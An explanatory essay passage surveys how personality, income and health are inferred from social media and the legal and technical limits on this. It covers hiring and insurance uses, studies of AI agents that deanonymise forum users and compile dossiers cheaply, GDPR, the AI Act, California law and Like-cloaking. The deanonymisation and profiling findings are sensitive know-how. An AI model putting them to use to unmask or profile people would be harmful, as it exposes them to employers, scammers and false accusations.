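The company gains little. The 800 people it keeps are, on average, 0.12 standard deviations more conscientious than the whole pool. If conscientiousness correlated with job performance at 0.2 (an assumed figure) and the model's errors were unrelated to performance, they would perform about 0.02 standard deviations better than the pool on average.

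Errors also repeat when many employers buy the same score. If ten companies each rejected a random fifth of applicants, someone who applied to all ten would have about one chance in ten million of being rejected by all of them. If all ten used the same score with the same cut-off, the chance would be one in five.

### Hiring

Employers have long looked applicants up online, and software now does part of this. Michelle (2026), in *Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence*, reports that more employers are adopting tools that analyse public online activity before making an offer. These tools can search for threats or slurs without estimating anyone's traits, so their spread doesn't show how many employers use personality scores.

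Humantic AI and Crystal sell personality scores estimated from material such as CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Alene Rhea and colleagues audited both in 2022 and found that Crystal often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether they submitted it as a PDF or as plain text. An applicant's personality doesn't depend on a file format, so at least one of the two scores must have been wrong.

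The hiring lawsuits of 2026 mostly concern scores other than personality traits inferred from social media. The Daily Dot's *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Scored Job Applicants Using Billions of Data Points* (2026) describes a suit accusing Eightfold, a supplier to Fortune 500 companies, of secretly scoring applicants from scraped personal data before any human saw their applications. Eightfold denies scraping social media. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), the case tests whether such scores fall under the US law on consumer reports, which covers credit files. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which sells human resources software, must face claims in California that its screening tools unlawfully weeded out applicants. Those claims concern bias, not traits inferred from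 social media.

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta say that when the company was choosing whom to lay off, AI tools gave lower scores to employees on protected leave because they had less activity to measure (Curl, 2026, *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs*). The data came from the workplace, but the scores allegedly fell for the same reason that the extraversion estimate of Ruth's brother fell when he stopped posting.

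### Insurance and credit

The British insurer Admiral planned to use personality to price car insurance. In November 2016 it announced a scheme to give discounts to first-time drivers who let it analyse their Facebook posts and Likes and who scored well. Writing lists, or arranging to meet friends at a set time and place, would count as signs of conscientiousness, and heavy use of exclamation marks as a sign of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the plan just before the launch because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide who is eligible for a product. As a result, nobody found out whether the scores predicted accidents.

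Admiral said the scheme was voluntary and could only lower prices. But if such discounts became common, drivers who kept their posts private would pay more than similar drivers who shared them.

Like advertisers, insurers can profit from estimates that are right only on average. Suppose drivers in the upper half by estimated conscientiousness cost 5% less in claims. Giving them 5% off makes business sense even though a model with a correlation of 0.35 puts about 39 drivers in 100 in the wrong half. A careful driver placed in the lower half pays more because she resembles careless people online. Pricing by age can also overcharge careful drivers, but a driver knows her age and can correct a mistake about it.

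In the early 2010s, the start-up Lenddo made loans in countries such as the Philippines based partly on applicants' online contacts. Having a Facebook friend who was late in repaying Lenddo counted against an applicant. Lenddo's scoring of these contacts did not involve a personality test.

More recently, according to *AI Profiling Builds Scores From 150+ Data Points* (Chen, 2026), the Dutch privacy regulator issued a warning at the end of October 2026 about debt collectors whose AI ranks people with no human checking the result, a practice it called potentially discriminatory. The regulator found that agencies rank people this way, but it is only suspected that any of them rank debtors by inferred traits.

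### Borders, police and intelligence agencies

Governments openly screen social media at borders. The United States has asked most visa applicants for their social media usernames since 2019. In June 2025 the State Department began telling applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and in December it extended this to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas. These applicants can no longer freely choose privacy settings that might have limited profiling. Officers look for things such as hostility to the United States, and the announced policies don't mention personality.

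In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked contractors for software that would use public data, including social media, to estimate the probability that a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". More than 50 computer scientists and other experts objected that no such software could work, partly because nobody can say what it should be trained to predict. The agency dropped the idea in 2018.

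Police use is harder to assess. In September 2026, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to law enforcement, was testing a tool that extends a face match to possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts, as Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. The tool looks for facts about people rather than inferring their personality, but it would give an officer with a photograph of a stranger the social media accounts that a trait model needs.

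Intelligence agencies disclose even less. Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, published in November 2026, summarises the campaign group's year of research into the British agencies. The group found it difficult to establish how they use AI, since the public can't obtain their records under freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore can't confirm or rule out fears that these agencies profile people's traits.

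### Fraud

Criminals might use trait scores to pick people who are likely to fall for a scam. The evidence that this would work is poor, as the phishing study of 17 women showed, and none of the cases described here involves a fraudster using trait scores this way.

Criminals can also research victims without inferring their personality, which is a more immediate concern. *AI-powered OSINT*, published on the security company ESET's site WeLiveSecurity, warns that AI is making it cheaper and easier for criminals to research potential victims. ESET sells protection against such attacks, but the warning fits the measured costs described below. A fraudster who knows the name of someone's daughter and the town she is travelling in can write a convincing request for money, and an uncertain estimate of the victim's agreeableness would add little.

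### Income and mental health

Models trained on Likes and posts can also estimate facts that can affect people more directly than a Big Five score. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies and listed 14 attributes inferred from digital footprints. Most studies dealt with gender or age, but 13 estimated income and nine estimated aspects of health.

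In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues surveyed Americans about their 2014 income and obtained their Facebook data with consent. Of 7,180 respondents, they kept the 2,623 who passed an attention check and had at least 10 Likes and 500 words of status updates. Much as in the earlier work on personality, they condensed the Likes to 300 numbers and the posts to 700, then fitted a regression to predict the logarithm of income.

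Income estimates from Facebook Likes correlated with reported income at 0.27, estimates from posts at 0.41, and estimates from both at 0.43. The combined estimates were slightly better than most personality estimates and would place about 64 people in 100 in the correct half of earners. A model that used age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the person's postcode area reached 0.42, so Facebook data predicted income about as well as the answers to a fairly intrusive form. Combining all these data with personality scores gave 0.49.

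Some of the clues were predictable. People with higher incomes wrote about flights, beaches and holidays, while people with lower incomes used more phrases such as "I need" and more words such as "hurt" and "bored". The volunteers averaged 822 Likes and over 18,000 words of posts, so accuracy would probably be lower for someone who rarely posts.

Matz and colleagues demonstrated such income estimates and described two hypothetical ways to misuse them. Lenders could aim expensive payday loans at the people who most need money and can least afford the interest. Employers could estimate an applicant's current salary and offer just enough to beat it. By late 2017, several American cities had passed laws that stop employers from asking about past pay, since the answer can carry old pay gaps into a new job, but an employer with a model could estimate an applicant's pay without asking.

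One of the better tests of predicting mental health from social media used medical records instead of a questionnaire. In 2018 a team led by Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers behind the open-vocabulary work, compared the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Using only posts written before the diagnosis, their model reached an AUC of 0.69, about as accurate as a short screening questionnaire.

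A doctor can follow up a positive screening result with a conversation, but an employer is more likely to act on it. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 staff are depressed, and the company flags the 100 people with the highest scores from a model with that AUC. If scores follow a bell curve among both depressed and non-depressed staff, about 25 of the flagged people are depressed and 75 are not, while 75 depressed staff are not flagged. For many people a model may be unnecessary, because a chatbot has already stored what they told it about their health.

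### Attaching a profile to a name

A trait score for an anonymous account can lead to badly chosen ads, but its owner can't lose a job over it until someone works out who they are. The effort of identifying people used to protect most of them well, because an investigator needed hours to find out who ran a pseudonymous account, and paying for that was rarely worthwhile.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much protection online anonymity still provides. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then correctly identified 226 of them, misidentified 25, and gave up on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

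In further tests, the researchers matched accounts against large pools of candidates. Their methods, which used a language model, found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of their guesses were right. The best method without a language model found almost none at that precision. People who had written more were easier to match. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, the method matched 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

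These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page doesn't care much about anonymity, and the researchers say that such profiles are easier to identify than most. They also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work, without a list of the scientists' identities to check against. They judged that the agent had identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed past research, and that two other identifications were wrong.

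Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, instead started with the names of consenting volunteers and had an agent write a dossier on each from sources anyone can query online. They used three professional investigators as a baseline. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived.

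According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $284 per person. The agent matched their score for $16, hence the finding that it was 18 times cheaper. At about $70 per person, it answered 78% correctly. The investigators could use their own databases and AI tools but couldn't interview anyone or visit an address, so the comparison covers only the online part of their job.

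At those rates, profiling 1,000 applicants would cost an employer $16,000 instead of $284,000. Simpler profiles can cost even less. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports over 90% factual accuracy for profiles made in under ten minutes and for less than three dollars, starting from little more than a name and an affiliation. It lists automated screening by headhunters and targeted phishing among the likely motives for such profiling.

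The dossiers of Paleka and colleagues were much longer. They averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100 each. The researchers produced them for about 140 people, 89 of whom read theirs in full and rated it. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the ratings:

- Accuracy averaged 8.2 out of 10.
- 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.
- 80% found at least one thing that startled them, and the median number of such findings was 11.
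- 97% found at least one error.

One volunteer's dossier revealed an affair by showing that two relationships had overlapped. Another included a home address that the volunteer believed was not online. The median volunteer thought a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier.

The dossiers are highly accurate, but nearly all contain errors because they are long. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of statements were false, or about 19 per dossier, assuming 20 words per statement. Some errors were harmless, such as one that identified a family cat with a Facebook page as the volunteer's sister. In another dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements could do significant harm. Because most statements in a dossier are correct,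 a recruiter would have little reason to doubt the false ones.

Linking an account to a name gives employers and officials far more to score, including posts that people wrote under another name because they didn't want an employer to read them. It doesn't make the trait scores more accurate, and neither the deanonymisation study nor the dossier study measured personality. The links can also be wrong, and at 90% precision, one in ten matched applicants would be judged on a stranger's posts.

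### Do people behave differently once they know?

Profiling can also affect people who have never been scored, if they avoid lawful activities because they think they might be. This is called a chilling effect. It depends on what people believe about profiling, so inaccurate scores can cause it as easily as accurate ones.

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson paid more than 250 participants to try out what seemed to be a new social media site, where the other users were bots. Participants wrote posts, Liked things and filled in profiles. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and offered each participant a report of what a language model had inferred about them. Most said they expected to think more carefully in future about what their online activity might reveal.

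Participants stated this intention minutes after being surprised, to researchers who plainly hoped to hear it. As earlier sections described, telling people how advertisers had targeted them barely changed how they responded to the ads, which gives some reason to doubt that the intention would last. Many participants had also described themselves as protective of their data before the study began, yet they still judged the model's profiles of them accurate.

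Other people react with resignation. Chen and colleagues analysed the comments on a widely shared social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students. The commenters mostly expressed concern, and they often sounded helpless. People who think nothing they do will help have little reason to change their behaviour. But people who comment on such a post are unlikely to be typical.

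The evidence is better for state surveillance, where researchers have recorded what people did. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became news. The drop suggests that some people stopped reading these articles even though reading them is legal. But users who learn that a company has estimated their neuroticism may not react like readers who feared the security services.

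People who want to avoid a bad score can't tell which Likes or posts would lower it, so the only dependable precaution is to post and Like less of everything. Whether many people do this because of personality profiling is unknown. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of volunteers their inferred traits and counting everyone's posts over the following months.

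## What does the law say about traits that were inferred rather than disclosed?

Suppose a company uses a man's public social media account to estimate his extraversion and neuroticism, though he never took a personality test, and sells the scores to any buyer. Few laws mention personality, so what he can do about the scores depends mostly on general rules about personal data, which vary by where he lives.

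| What he might demand | European Union | California | US state with no general privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see the scores | Yes | Yes | Only if the seller supplies employers, lenders or insurers |
| To stop the sale | Yes for marketing, and usually otherwise | Yes | No |
| To have the scores deleted | Usually, once he has objected | Probably, through a state website | No |
| A human review of a decision | Yes, if the score largely settled it | For some decisions, from 2027 | No |

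### Is an estimate personal data?

The main EU law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and an online identifier such as a username is enough. A neuroticism score of 3.6 attached to a person's username is therefore covered, even if the score is wrong and the person never supplied it.

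The company could reply that the score is its own opinion. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on interpreting EU law, gave that argument some support in 2014, when it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. But in 2017, in the case of a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, it held that the examiner's comments were his personal data. A neuroticism score looks much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis.

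Calculating the score is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The definition does not mention personality, but the aspects it lists, such as performance at work, health, interests, reliability and behaviour, are only examples.

The GDPR also binds foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so a company can't avoid it by moving abroad. It doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so a former partner is probably free to paste someone's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity, but an employer or landlord is not.

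Removing his name might help the company more. *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes a September 2025 CJEU ruling on data in which codes replace names. Such data can remain personal for the organisation that holds the key but be anonymous for a buyer who can't work out who the people are. A file of only trait scores would probably be anonymous for the buyer. A file that includes people's posts might not be, because an AI agent can now identify many forum users for a few dollars each.

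### Does the company have a lawful reason to score him?

Under the GDPR, processing personal data is unlawful unless one of six grounds applies. Ruth's brother hasn't consented and has no contract with the company, so its only realistic ground is that it has a "legitimate interest" that his own interests don't override. His posts being public is not a ground in itself.

In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU set strict conditions for relying on a legitimate interest. Meta was collecting data about Facebook users from other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. The court held that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest only if it had told users what the interest was, processed no more than was strictly necessary for it, and could show that users' rights didn't outweigh it. The court also held that processing based on a contract must be indispensable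 to the service the user signed up for, and that mentioning the processing in the contract's terms is not enough.

A company that sells personality scores to any buyer would struggle to meet each of these conditions. It can hardly show that the processing is strictly necessary when it doesn't know how buyers will use the scores.

A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must also inform them within a month, or when it first passes the data on if that is sooner. The notice has to include the source and the categories of data. The company is exempt if informing people would take "a disproportionate effort", and one with millions of profiles and no email addresses will claim this exception. People can't use most of their other rights against a company they don't know exists.

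### When does a trait score get special protection?

The GDPR prohibits processing some kinds of data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The list covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation, but not personality traits.

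A company can still fall under the prohibition if its model deduces something on the list. The leading case is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing the name counts as processing specially protected data.

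The court's reasoning matters for neuroticism because it covers data about mental health. The GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" health, and the court found that this difference in wording does not mean health data need a more direct link to a person's health. One reason was that the GDPR's definition of health data refers to information that reveals a person's health status, including mental health. The court concluded that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the special protection.

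According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight*, it makes no difference whether a company meant to process sensitive data or whether the information revealed is accurate. A company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its model is inaccurate. Philosophers, by contrast, disagree about whether a false score can violate privacy.

If the company relabels high neuroticism as "depression risk", it is processing health data. The neuroticism score itself is harder to classify, because a high score is not a diagnosis, but people with high scores are more likely to become depressed. The court has not required certainty. In *Lindenapotheke*, a case about an online pharmacy, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

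How probable the inference must be is still unsettled. If any correlation were enough, Liking "Britney Spears" would be data about a man's sexual orientation, and almost everything on a social network would be specially protected. If the link had to be nearly certain, no statistical model would qualify. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law-firm commentary, suggests that C-184/20 could have significant practical consequences, and the wide reading does seem to cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. An insurer that bought neuroticism scores to avoid customers likely to claim for depression would struggle to argue that the scores reveal nothing about health.

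The company might rely on another exception, for data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the CJEU held that clicking a Like button on a website meets this standard only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the settings, to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. Ruth's brother's public posts may pass that test, but he did not publish the conclusions a model drew from them. On a similar point, the court ruled in 2024 that Meta could not use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, for advertising just because he had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event.

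The Meta ruling also protects people whom a company profiles through their friends. The court held that the prohibition applies to processing whether the sensitive information concerns the user or "any other natural person".

These rules could become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether data are personal would depend more on the particular holder's ability to identify the person. A leaked draft would also have limited special protection to data that directly reveal sensitive facts, undoing much of C-184/20, but the Commission left that change out of the published proposal.

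### Seeing, correcting and removing the scores

Ruth's brother can ask the company whether it holds data about him. If it does, it must give him a copy, including the scores, and tell him where it got the data and who has received it. The request is free, he doesn't have to give a reason, and the company has a month to answer, or three if the request is complicated. The volunteers who donated their ChatGPT memories to researchers used the same right to get them.

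He can also demand that the company correct inaccurate data, but it isn't obvious when an estimate is inaccurate. If he takes a questionnaire and scores 2.4 for neuroticism, the company can answer that its score of 3.6 was only an estimate with a wide margin of error. The GDPR requires data to be accurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed", so the same score may be accurate enough for choosing an advertising audience but not for judging his job application. While the company checks his complaint, he can require it to store the score without otherwise using it. To prove the error, he will probably have to show the company his questionnaire results.

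Objecting is more promising. The European Union gives everyone an absolute right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. For other uses based on a legitimate interest, a person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it can demonstrate compelling reasons that override theirs. After a successful objection, the person can have the scores erased. Neither step affects the model, which the company built from other people's data, or any scores a competitor may have produced.

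### When a score decides something

European Union law also gives people the right to refuse decisions made entirely by software, whether or not it uses a profile, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would normally cover a rejected job application but not a badly chosen advertisement. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

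For years this rule seemed easy to avoid, because the company that calculates a score usually doesn't make the decision. The CJEU largely closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The case was the court's first interpretation of the rule, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the agency's clients give it "a determining role". If an employer automatically rejects the 200 applicants with the lowest conscientiousness estimates, then on this reasoning the seller of the estimates has made a prohibited decision unless an exception applies. If a recruiter also considers a CV and an interview, the seller probably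 has not, though it would be hard to prove how much attention the recruiter paid to them.

A person who has faced such a decision can ask how it came about. The case that settled what the answer must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out the standard:

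- The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.
- It may be appropriate to show how different data would have changed the result.
- If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

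A company using the invented formula from the first section could give a good explanation in one sentence, saying that it estimated extraversion at 3.3 because the account has 1,000 followers and five posts a week, and that with 100 followers the estimate would have been 2.9. A reader could then see how little the score has to do with the job. The company couldn't give such a simple explanation for a model with 5,106 features, like the one Park and colleagues trained on status updates, or for a chatbot, whose stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

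The law requires explanations for automated decisions involving personality only when the decision is significant and a trait score largely determined it. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* describes the requirement without these conditions, which most commercial uses of trait scores don't meet.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by what people use them for, and two of its bans mention personality. Both have applied since 2 February 2025.

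The first ban, on social scoring, covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". Such scoring is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Selling a neuroticism score is therefore not automatically illegal, but a landlord who used one derived from Facebook posts to turn away tenants would risk breaking the law. The ban applies to private companies as well as governments.

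The second ban is on predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely," the ban may not cover tools that combine a trait score with other data, such as past arrests.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk", including recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, document how they work and allow for human oversight. A supplier can normally avoid these duties by showing that its tool performs only a minor task, but not if the tool profiles people, so a personality score for job applicants is always high-risk. Car insurance and ordinary advertising aren't on the list, so Admiral's abandoned plan to price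 car insurance from Facebook posts would not count as high-risk.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were late. The duties may therefore not yet apply when someone applies for a job in late 2026.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) deals with inferred traits more directly than the GDPR does. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting traits such as preferences, psychological trends, predispositions and intelligence. An extraversion score clearly fits this definition. The law applies to large businesses and to any business that gets at least half its revenue from selling personal information, so it would cover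 a company that makes most of its money selling trait scores.

Businesses had doubted whether they had to show people inferences they had made themselves. In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that they must. The duty applies whether the business made the inference or bought it, and even if the underlying facts were public. A business can withhold its algorithm as a trade secret, but not the inference.

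The opinion is persuasive but doesn't bind the courts, and the law has changed since. Since 2023 the CCPA has excluded information that people have themselves made available to the general public. A seller could argue that this also excludes a score built only from public posts. The attorney general's reasoning suggests that the score is still covered, because the inference is new information that the person never published.

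If Ruth's brother lived in California, he could see the scores, ask the company to correct them, and order it to stop selling them. He might not be able to have them deleted, because the CCPA's right to deletion applies to information the business collected from him, which arguably leaves out a score it calculated. A separate law, the Delete Act, helps with data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, and brokers have had to act on the requests since August.

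From January 2027, businesses that let automated systems make significant decisions about Californians, such as whether to hire them, must explain how the systems work and in most cases offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human. Californians generally can't sue over violations of these rights, except for data breaches, so they depend on the attorney general or the state's privacy agency to act.

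Regulators have begun to pursue cases involving inferences. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles suggesting that a reader already had a particular illness. That inference could be drawn from the titles without a machine learning model.

### A state with no general privacy law

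About 20 US states have general privacy laws, and some of these now cover inferences. In states without such a law, people usually have no right to see the personality scores inferred about them, correct them or stop their sale, because the United States has no general federal privacy law either.

The law most likely to help someone whose traits were inferred is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970. It defines a "consumer report" broadly enough to include any information bearing on someone's character, reputation or "personal characteristics" if its purpose is to help decide whether they get a job, a loan or insurance. A company that sells people's neuroticism scores to employers for screening would probably fall under the law. The people scored could then see their files and dispute errors. Employers would need their permission to get the reports, and would have to tell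 them before rejecting them because of what the reports said. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following these rules. The pending lawsuit against Eightfold concerns the same law.

If the company sells the same score to advertisers, the law doesn't apply. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring more data brokers under the law, and withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

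The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did over Cambridge Analytica. In January 2025 it finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, a location-data company that it accused of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion based on where their phones had been. The order stops only that company from misusing sensitive locations, and it doesn't give anyone a right to see what a company has inferred about them.

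### A right to reasonable inferences

In the EU and California, people can find out about a score more easily than they can challenge it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that data protection law gives people considerable control over the data that go into a model but very little over its output, which is what affects them.

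Their proposal applies to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

1. The data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. The inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose or decision in question.
3. The data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

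The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

An employer that screened applicants by neuroticism estimated from their posts might fail the first test, because people don't write to friends with a recruiter in mind. It might fail the second, because most jobs don't require an unusually calm person. It would almost certainly fail the third, because at the pooled correlation of 0.33, the model puts about 39 in 100 people on the wrong side of the median. An advertiser using the same scores to choose between two pictures of a hotel would probably not be making a high-risk inference.

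The right would fill gaps in existing law, although one objection is that the GDPR makes it unnecessary. The GDPR already requires data to be relevant, accurate and fairly processed, and companies must be able to demonstrate that they comply, but these principles don't specify how accurate an estimate has to be. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings, which came after the proposal, strengthened people's position, but both concern automated decisions, so they do little for someone whose score influences a human's decision or circulates among data brokers.

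Wachter and Mittelstadt don't give a numerical threshold for reliability either, which is a more serious problem. A statistician couldn't tell a judge whether a correlation of 0.33 is "reliable" without knowing what the company does with it. Regulators could set thresholds for particular uses, such as hiring, more easily than a court could set one for all uses.

Requiring accuracy might also encourage surveillance, because a company whose scores fail the third test has an obvious reason to collect more posts, Likes and contacts. The first test is meant to prevent this, but "acceptable" is even vaguer than "reliable".

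Others worry that limits on inference would restrict free expression. People form unreasonable opinions of each other all the time, and the law mostly leaves them alone. The objection also has legal force in the United States, where the Supreme Court relied on free-speech grounds in 2011 to strike down a Vermont law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions. I find the objection weak against rules for hiring and insurance, where the law already limits what companies may consider, and stronger against a general rule about what anyone may infer.

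Some American states have meanwhile adopted parts of the idea without using its name. A Minnesota law in force since July 2025 covers people affected by profiling in a significant decision. They can question the result, learn the reason for it and, if the data were wrong, have the decision made again. A 2025 amendment to Connecticut's privacy law extends the right of access to inferences about a person, starting in July 2026. Neither state requires a company to show in advance that its inferences are reliable.

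## Which technical and platform measures reduce the inference?

Legal rights to object to data use or have data deleted help only against a company that someone knows about. Technical measures can also work against strangers, because they change the data a model receives. Users can take some measures alone, while others need a platform or the maker of a language model to act.

### Hiding Likes from the model

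Suppose a platform shows an advertisement to everyone whose estimated openness is above 4.0. By the toy formula for Likes, Ruth's brother scores 4.3 if he has Liked both Museums and Poetry. If the platform let him hide Poetry from its model, he could lower his score to 3.9 and stop seeing the advertisement. His friends could still see that he had Liked Poetry.

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues measured how many Likes people would have to hide to avoid an inference, a practice they called "cloaking." They rebuilt the 2013 Likes model with data on 164,883 American myPersonality volunteers. For each of 23 attributes, they took the 10% of users with the highest scores. They removed each person's Likes one at a time, starting with the page that raised the score most, until the person dropped out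 of the top 10%.

| Attribute | Likes to hide, standard model | Likes to hide, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.4 | 58 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.7 | 24 |
| Agreeableness | 5.0 | 9 |
| Openness | 6.7 | 37 |
| Neuroticism | 9.1 | 125 |
| Average of all 23 | 7.5 | 51 |

With the standard model, people had to hide only about 3% of their Likes to stop it from flagging them. Those it had flagged wrongly had to hide 5.6 Likes on average, compared with 9.9 for those it had flagged correctly.

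Naive Bayes is a simple alternative that treats every Like as separate evidence. If someone Likes ten pages about parties, the model counts much the same evidence ten times, so hiding two or three of those Likes makes little difference. In the fuller working paper (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015), switching to naive Bayes reduced accuracy by only about 5%. A company could therefore offer users a "hide" button but make it almost useless by switching to this model.

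Even with the standard model, the small numbers make cloaking look more effective than it is. The procedure stops as soon as someone leaves the top tenth, so the model still ranks that person above almost 90% of users. That is enough to avoid an advertiser who targets only the top tenth, but it would barely change the ranking for an employer who ranks every applicant.

Chen and colleagues did not test what happens when a company retrains its model. They assumed that retraining is rare, or that the company keeps training on the hidden Likes. If thousands of people hid the same pages from training as well as from prediction, a new model would probably rely more on related pages they had left visible.

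Cloaking also becomes less effective as people Like more things. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*. They set aside a random half of each volunteer's Likes, cloaked the people in the top 5% for an attribute, and then gradually restored the Likes they had set aside. Of those cloaked for being male, 57.6% were still hidden after their Likes had grown by 10%, and 21.5% after their Likes had doubled.

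Hiding whole groups of related pages, including any that the person Likes later, kept 86.6% hidden after the doubling. However, this method requires hiding more Likes. One user who could otherwise escape the label "Republican" by hiding 2 of 88 Likes had to hide 16. The data had no dates, so the simulation assumes that people's tastes stay the same.

Goethals and colleagues cloaked gender, politics and sexual orientation, and checked how well the remaining Likes predicted the Big Five. In most cases accuracy barely fell. They treat any drop as a disadvantage for users who want personalised services, and say their study can't show how much it matters. Someone worried about personality profiling would want a larger drop, but hiding another attribute usually leaves their trait scores largely intact.

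Cloaking protects only the person who does it, and only if the platform cooperates. Chen and colleagues note that if a model also used data about friends, a user might have to remove friends as well as Likes. People can delete Likes and posts without the platform's help, but they don't know which ones matter to the inference. *Profiling for Pennies*, by a different Chen and colleagues, lists archives, caches and mirror sites among the places where deleted material persists. That team did help some volunteers get material removed, including copies, by sending publishers specific erasure requests.

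### False signals and rewritten posts

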